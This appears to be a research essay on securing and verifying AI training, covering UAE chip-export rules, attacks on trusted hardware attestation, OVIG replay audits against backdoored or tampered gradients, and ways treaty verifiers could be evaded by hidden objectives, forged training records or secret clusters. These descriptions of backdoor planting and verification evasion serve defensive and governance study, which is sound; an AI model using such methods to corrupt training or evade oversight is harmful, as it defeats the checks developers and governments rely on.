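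An earlier regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, regulated model weights directly. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that it barred exports of the most advanced closed models' weights to one group of countries. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or a close ally could store them, in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. By July 2026 the administration had not formally repealed or replaced the rule, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

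A later draft US rule would have required permits for chip exports worldwide. Capacity's *Washington AI Nvidia chip rules could threaten digital sovereignty* reports that buyers planning large clusters might have had to accept visits from US officials. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

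In July 2026, the department loosened the rules for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives UAE government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies access to advanced AI chips without a license. The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or successfully apply to keep it.

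The July rule sets no standards for securing data centers or weights. It still limits who may use the chips and for what. For example, Covington notes that exporters still need a license if the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence. A host could obey the rule and still copy an American customer's model. The two governments may have privately agreed on stricter terms, but outsiders can't assess them. The rules may also tighten again, since in November 2026 Hancock found members of Congress pushing to add chip controls to the annual defense bill.

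### How far trusted hardware helps

When another company or state hosts the machines, a trusted execution environment may be the only barrier between the host and the weights. The developer sends the weights encrypted. Each machine signs an attestation report identifying the software it has loaded, and the developer releases the decryption key only to machines that have loaded approved software. The host's staff should then see only encrypted data.

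Chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and the level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for tamper protection around the parts of the chip and memory where data is unencrypted during a calculation. The draft also describes Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that protects the AI chip even if the server's main processor is compromised. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor.

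Physical attacks have become cheap. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. A host with one of these signing keys can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the developer will send it the weights. The researchers showed that the attack also defeats Nvidia's GPU protection.

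Protection can also slow training severely. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that a training step on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. Most of the delay came from encrypting and authenticating the gradients that the GPUs exchanged. Blackwell chips encrypt their direct links in hardware, and Nvidia says this barely affects their speed. That should remove much of the delay within a group of linked GPUs, but it doesn't show how much protection would slow a run on thousands of machines, which also exchange gradients over ordinary networks.

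A host could compensate with stricter control of the building. In the facilities that Thiergart and colleagues envisage, the most sensitive machines sit in shielded racks, and only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter unescorted, always in pairs. OpenAI or Oracle could in principle run the inner rooms of a leased building this way, escorting the landlord's electricians, but the local government could still send in the police.

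### Auditing rented training with OVIG

OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues, doesn't rely on the host's hardware at all. They designed it for customers who rent machines to post-train an existing open model, and it works as follows:

1. The customer publishes the full recipe, including the starting model, the data and its order, the random seeds and the update rule.
2. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, and posts fingerprints of the saved states on a blockchain.
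3. A random draw then selects some of the intervals.
4. Each member of an audit committee starts from the saved state at the beginning of a selected interval and repeats the training up to its end.
5. The members compute a gradient on the same batch of data twice, once with the weights they arrived at and once with the provider's. If the two differ too much, the provider fails.

The team compares gradients instead of weights because clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

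To set limits on how much gradients may differ, the customer first runs a short stretch of honest training on different types of GPU (the team used ten). The customer records the largest honest difference for each number in the gradient, then finds the values that, for example, 50% and 90% of these differences fall below. The limits are three times those values. A provider has to stay within all of them, so it can't hide a large change to a few numbers among millions of unchanged ones.

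Su and colleagues tested the check against four kinds of cheating, using two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. The provider skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with less precision than promised, or altered the input, in some cases by a single token. The check caught every instance in the intervals it examined, and on average the differences were hundreds to millions of times the limits. It wrongly flagged honest work at most 1.1% of the time, when the team applied limits from one dataset to another.

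They also tested a provider that knew the limits and tried to stay within them. It added a small multiple of a malicious gradient to the honest one, aiming to change 100 predictions that the model had only just got right. Without a check, the attack changed 86 of them in the larger language model. OVIG let through only about a millionth of the malicious gradient, and no prediction changed. A simpler check on the distance between weights also stopped the attack when the committee compared every step, but failed completely when it compared only once every 2,000 steps.

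Under OVIG's limits, 100 steps of this attack raised the model's score for the wrong answer by an average of 0.0000034, compared with 0.618 without a check. If such shifts kept adding up for a million steps, they would reach about 0.034, enough to change only predictions that were almost tied. Su and colleagues leave out attacks on the optimizer's stored records, which is a larger gap than the short length of the attack.

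The audit adds 14.3% to the computation when five committee members each replay 5% of the training in intervals of 2,000 steps. Replaying 1% adds 3.1%, and replaying 10% adds 28.4%. Short intervals add far more computation because the committee has to load and verify more saved states. With one-step intervals, a 5% audit raises the total computation to 16 times that of unaudited training.

These figures come from a job that trained only 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights, and they exclude the overhead of setting the limits. A frontier run that updates every weight would have to save and move much larger states.

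### Would a deposit deter a state?

A random audit misses some cheating, so OVIG also requires the provider to put down a deposit, which it loses if it fails. Su and colleagues assume that providers are economically rational, meaning that they do whatever has the highest expected payoff. Honest work then pays better if

(p − e) × (R + D) > S + (1 − p) × V

where p is the chance of catching the cheating, e is the chance of failing an honest provider, R is the provider's fee, D is the deposit, S is what cheating saves in training costs, and V is what successful cheating is worth to the provider. For the team's small job, a deposit of $493 was enough with a 5% audit.

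The sum changes if V is large. The table assumes that a backdoor in a leading model would be worth $10 billion to the host's government. It sets e at 0.5%, as the team does, and ignores S.

| Chance of catching the host | Fee and deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | $0.1 billion |
| 90% | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion |
| 5% | $211 billion |

If the committee audits 5% of intervals, it has a 99% chance of catching a host that corrupts 90 of them, and an ordinary contract could cover the penalty. That chance falls to 5% if the host instead substitutes a backdoored model within a single interval, and no host would put down a $211 billion deposit to cover the penalty for that.

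A government may also care little about money when its security is at stake, and it could blame a failed audit on a rogue employee or a faulty chip. But a state that depends on American technology has more to lose than a deposit. The UAE would risk its chip supply and its defense partnership with the United States. If such losses count, the assumption of rationality fits a state fairly well in normal times but badly in a crisis, when the government may expect to lose those benefits anyway.

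The committee is another difficulty, because most of its members must be honest, which here means beyond the reach of the host's government. OVIG also doesn't keep the data private during audits, so a developer with a secret model would be unlikely to show it to outsiders. The developer would instead replay the work on its own machines. If those machines had different chips from the host's, it could still use OVIG's limits.

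### Theft matters more if the model is secret

A foreign host that forges an attestation could steal or corrupt a secret model on its machines. Theft is still easier, so gradient integrity is not the main concern in this setting.

The developer can also check for corruption later, though it can do nothing comparable after a theft. It can move the model to its own machines, replay parts of the training before release, and replay more if it becomes suspicious.

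A later check by random replay would probably miss a single substitution. Measuring how far the weights moved might also miss it, because a little fine-tuning can be enough to plant a backdoor. Only a full replay would show whether a substitution occurred, but a developer with enough trusted machines to do that quickly could have trained the model on them instead. Full replay therefore makes sense mainly for a developer that needs the model soon but can wait months to verify it.

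Replaying 1% of 100,000 training steps at home would also require moving 1,000 saved states, each 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Sending them over 90 days would take a connection of about 12 gigabits per second, which could carry a stolen copy of the weights in 22 minutes. Shipping about 133 terabytes a day on encrypted drives would avoid opening such a connection. Moving the replay pool to the host's country would avoid the transfer but put the pool within the host's reach.

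### Replay or training at home

The alternative is to train sensitive models at home, which lowers the risks of both theft and corruption but may cost more or take longer if power and chips are scarce. The invented figures below show how much extra a developer should be willing to pay to do a $1 billion run at home. Compared with training at home, hosting adds a 5% chance of theft and a 1% chance of corruption. Corruption would cost $10 billion, as would theft of a secret model. Replay costs $10 million and halves the risk of corruption.

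| | Secret model | Model the developer will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from theft | $500 million | Close to zero |
| Expected loss from corruption, with replay | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of replay | $10 million | $10 million |
| Most it is worth paying extra to train at home | $560 million | $60 million |

A replay audit is worth buying in both columns because it costs $10 million and saves $50 million. For the secret model, though, it barely affects the choice of location. The developer should be willing to pay up to 56% more to train at home, almost entirely because of the risk of theft. For the model it will publish, integrity is nearly the whole problem, so the developer should host abroad with a replay audit unless training at home costs less than 6% extra. OVIG's customers start from open models, so they are close to this second case, though they may have private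 data to protect.

Training at home protects a secret model only while the weights stay there. If a developer trains in Texas and then serves the same model from Abu Dhabi, the host gets the finished weights anyway. A developer worried about the host would have to serve its most sensitive models at home too, and use the foreign site for open models or older ones whose theft would matter less.

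## Verifying an international agreement on AI training

A developer that trains abroad worries that its host might corrupt the run, but under an international agreement, other governments worry that the developer itself might break the rules. The developer is the prover, which claims to have followed a rule, and a rival government or an international body is the verifier, which checks that claim. The prover owns the machines, writes the code and keeps the records, and its own government may be helping it cheat.

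A developer replays its own training steps to find out whether someone interfered with its code and data, but a verifier replays a prover's steps to find out whether the declared code and data produced the declared model. A prover could train with a forbidden method and hand over the records of a compliant run.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how a verifier could check rules on models, data and code. They cover only large projects, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The prover first declares its large clusters and what it ran on them. The verifier then has to establish four things:

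1. The prover really did the work it declared.
2. That work follows the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. The prover has no other large clusters.

A prover that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If replay would expose a false declaration 99% of the time, but the verifier has only a 20% chance of finding a secret cluster, the prover will build the cluster. Improving replay won't raise the verifier's chance of catching the prover above about 20%.

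Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four points, so a second layer provides a backup if the first fails.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of what they ran | The prover has physical access, and neither side may trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | The best positions require redesigned hardware |
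| Power meters and other sensors | The verifier compares measured activity with the declared work, and replays samples of that work | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal a violation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal a violation | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

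Replay should be used alongside the sensors because a power meter measures roughly how much work the chips did, but not what the work was. The chips' own security features would provide the most information, but current ones are probably too easy to defeat. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The layers that depend on people need the least preparation. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, any of whom might have noticed a violation. This protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the work.

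### Which rules depend on gradients

A false gradient takes about as many operations to compute as a correct one, so a verifier that only has to count operations has little reason to check whether the gradients are correct.

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | Importance of gradient integrity |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the computing used to train a model | How many operations the chips performed | Low |
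| A pause on large training runs | That clusters are idle or only serving finished models | Low |
| Safety tests before release | That the tested model is the one in use | Moderate, since a backdoor could escape the tests |
| A ban on certain training data, such as weapons research | Which documents shaped the weights | High |
| A required or forbidden training method or objective | Which calculation produced each update | High |

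Many proposals concentrate on counting computing resources. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training above a computing threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed control regimes. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include a proof that the declared training took place.

Counting still requires some replay if the chips do several kinds of work, because a prover could pad its log with work it never did to hide time it spent on a forbidden run. The verifier would replay samples of the declared work to confirm that it was real, but small errors in the gradients wouldn't matter.

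Verifying a pause might not require replay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups, so that a model's answers could pass between groups but its gradients could not. At 1 gigabit per second, a full gradient for a trillion-weight model takes 4.4 hours to send. But the compression used for Covenant-72B would reduce this to less than four minutes, and participants in that run exchanged updates only every 20 minutes. The verifier would therefore need a much lower limit. At 1 megabit per second, each compressed exchange would take two and a half days.

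Verification has limits even where gradients matter. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could check a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because sampling and measurement errors could hide a small violation. A ban on weapons data would therefore be hard to enforce if a few hundred documents were enough to teach the forbidden skill.

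### Faithfulness and uniqueness

For rules that do depend on gradients, Baker and colleagues recommend partial re-execution, or replaying random samples of the declared work. They adopt the requirements of Choi and colleagues (2023) that a training record be faithful and unique. A record is faithful if running the declared steps gives the declared results, and unique if nobody could in practice have produced it without doing the declared training.

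Without faithfulness, a prover could attach an innocent list of documents to any model. Replay tests faithfulness directly, with the same sampling odds and need for repeatable calculations as when a developer checks its own cluster.

Uniqueness is harder to establish because a forged record can pass replay. A prover could splice together records of two runs, leaving a false step only where they join. If the record has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays ten, the verifier has a 1% chance of picking the bad one. A prover could also declare "training" code that just copies a finished model's weights from the data files. Replaying that code would give exactly the declared result, although no training took place.

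The verifier can rule out many forgeries by adding constraints:

- The starting weights and the order of the documents must be verifiably random, so the prover can't arrange them to reach a chosen result.
- The weights must not jump suddenly between checkpoints. This check is cheap enough to run on every segment, so it can find a splice that random replay would miss.
- Each checkpoint should show signs of having memorized the documents that the model supposedly saw last.

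Baker and colleagues also suggest a constraint on the form of the training code. Every update has to fit

W_new = W + u(g₁, g₂, …, gᵢ)

where W is the current weights, each g is the gradient of the declared loss on the declared documents, and u is the update rule. The documents can then affect the weights only through a gradient, which the verifier can recompute with its own software. The update rule must also be short, for instance under 10,000 characters of code, which leaves no room to store a model inside it.

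A prover could still choose a dishonest loss. Suppose it has already trained a forbidden model with weights W* and wants a training record that ends at W*. The loss ½‖W − W*‖² has the gradient W − W*, so ordinary training steps would move the weights straight to W*. But this gradient doesn't depend on the documents, so every worker would compute the same one. Honest gradients differ much more. If the true gradient has length 1 and each worker adds noise of length 10, as in the earlier clipping example, two honest workers' gradients have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01, where 1 means the same direction. Baker and colleagues propose checking a sample of gradients for suspicious similarity.

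These constraints block known forgeries, but nobody has proved that they block every possible forgery, and researchers have tested them only in limited experiments. Random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning when the model generates its own training data during training. The verifier would instead have to check how the model produced that data.

### What gradient statistics can show

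Replay gives the verifier's machines access to weights and documents that the prover would prefer to keep secret. A check that needed only summary statistics would reveal far less. *SciCheck* tests this option in addition to its replay method. The verifier trains a reference model with the declared recipe and records at least 13 statistics for each batch. Software then checks whether the prover's statistics look like those of honest training.

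The most useful statistic compares the mean m of the numbers in a gradient with their spread σ:

η = m² / (m² + σ²)

Flipping the signs of a share s of those numbers multiplies η by roughly (1 − 2s)². A 25% flip cuts η by three quarters, which is easy to detect. A 1% flip cuts it by only 4%, but noticeably damaged the model in the SENTINEL experiments.

Only replay caught fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics, because these looked no more unusual than honest runs. With both checks, *SciCheck* reached F1 scores between 0.906 and 0.976 on three small models while rejecting at most 4.4% of honest runs, and most of that accuracy came from replay.

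The largest of these models had 500,000 weights; a trillion-weight model has two million times as many. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mainly because the verifier had to train the reference model. That much computation would be prohibitive for a frontier run. *SciCheck* also assumes that the verifier follows the rules, but a rival government might use the process to spy or make false accusations.

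### A declared run with a hidden objective

Suppose a treaty forbids training models to attack computer networks. A developer declares a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs, or 216 million GPU-hours, to train an ordinary trillion-weight model, but secretly adds a second objective that rewards success in hacking exercises. The table shows four ways to hide the second objective.

| How the developer hides the objective | Replay | Network tap inside the cluster | Power accounting |
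|---|---|---|---|
| Adds it to every step but leaves it out of the record | Reveals it: the recomputed weights differ | Reveals it if the logged gradients are readable | Misses it if it adds only 1% to the work |
| Disguises it in the declared code or data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Finishes the declared run, then secretly trains a copy on the same cluster | Misses it | May reveal it | Misses it if the extra training is short |
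| Trains the copy on 100 GPUs elsewhere | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Replay catches the first method because the record doesn't match the weights. The developer might respond by forging a record that passes replay. To make this harder, a tap logs samples of the gradients that the servers exchange during training, before the developer knows which samples the verifier will check. A forged record would have to reproduce those gradients too.

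If the developer disguises the objective, every gradient is correct for the declared code and data, so the verifier has to inspect the code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a sample of documents to their sources and having an AI model look for anything suspicious. These checks are weak, since disguised examples like those in *Phantom Transfer* can get past an AI judge. The verifier could store the material and inspect it again when methods improve, which might deter a developer that expects consequences years later. An engineer who helped write the hidden objective could also report it.

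Training a copy after the declared run might take 0.1% of the GPU-hours, or about two hours of the whole cluster's time. If it also produces 0.1% of the traffic, checking 3,200 random samples gives the verifier a 96% chance of including at least one from the hidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sampling arithmetic for its own tap. The verifier would still have to recognize that the sample doesn't fit the declared work, and Baker and colleagues consider this kind of analysis an unsolved problem.

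Power accounting is much less precise because the verifier has to assume how efficiently the developer used its chips when estimating how many GPU-hours the declared run needed. Suppose the declared work would take all 216 million GPU-hours at 40% utilization. If the developer secretly reaches 50%, it finishes in 80% of the time and has 43 million GPU-hours to spare. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest developer reaches only 40%, a fifth of its GPU-hours will look suspicious. Detailed power patterns could reduce this uncertainty, but a developer might learn to imitate them.

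The 100 GPUs elsewhere could do the extra training in 90 days and are far too few to count as a large cluster. The developer would have to copy the weights to them. A tap on the cluster's outside connections could record that transfer, but the transfer would look normal if the treaty allowed the developer to serve the model from other sites.

### Machines that both sides trust

The verifier can't rely on a replay run on the prover's machines, because the prover could falsify the result, and the prover won't send its weights to the verifier's machines, where the verifier could steal them. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and operates the computers. The prover controls the outer room, monitors everyone who leaves, and lets out only a small amount of information, such as whether the run passed. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted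 computing infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

The choice of chips makes verification harder. Exact replay requires the same type of GPU that the prover used. If a company in the prover's country designed that GPU, it might contain a hidden function that falsifies the check. Using different chips brings back the problem of rounding differences. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the prover's type of GPU in servers whose other parts come from the verifier's suppliers, then repeating some of the work on different chips as a rough check. Simulating the prover's chips in software would avoid the problem, but one expert told them this takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

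Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It sits between the data center and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of whatever goes to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The verifier can later choose some hashes and demand a replay of the data behind them. The tap also rewrites packet headers and changes packet timing, since a prover could use either to send hidden messages.

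They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant for data centers that serve models to customers. It would make the results of hidden training harder to get out, but it wouldn't stop the training. The replay would still need a secure facility.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes building the checks into the servers. A "guarantee processor" next to the AI chips would monitor their work and apply the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. An enclosure that shows whether it has been opened is enough to verify past work, but guaranteeing future behavior would require one that disables the chip before an intruder could bypass the rules.

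The strongest version replaces the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, so all data on that connection, including gradients, would pass through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne work through a simpler use in detail: counting operations across many chips, which would be enough to verify a computing cap. A rule on data or objectives would require the processor to recognize what the chips were calculating, so disguised code would be a problem here too.

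By one estimate, developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with strong political support. A developer would rarely accept a 5% increase to protect its own gradients, but a government might, because without verification there might be no agreement.

Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. They estimated that new AI chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier training. Adding the processors to existing servers would be faster but would give a determined state more opportunities to disconnect them.

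### Better algorithms and secret clusters

Any limit on computing allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, as in the RAND estimate, then after two years a cap of 10²⁶ operations allows a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. A secret run that needs 8,000 chips today would need 1,000 two years from now. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't block a capability forever, but it could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before they spread.

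Replay cannot find secret clusters. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings, since a developer could spread a forbidden run over many small sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace. If too many chips are missing, even a careful check of gradients in the declared clusters offers little assurance that the agreement is being followed.

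### Talks and pilots in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not announced any limit on AI training that a verifier could check. Their current AI talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports. By mid-November, they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

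Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two sides agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

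Pressure for verification is coming partly from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, concluded that the available verification methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

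The known pilots are small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200 GPUs. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. In an earlier pilot, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used confidential computing to test a model without exposing its secrets. Lawfare argues that this approach could already work at scale, but it checks a model's properties, not how the developer trained it.

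According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, serious effort could make it possible to verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years. Export controls may provide the first large test of such verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers, and suggests that such methods could later support wider agreements. These methods would help a verifier find chips and enforce a computing cap, but they don't involve checking gradients.
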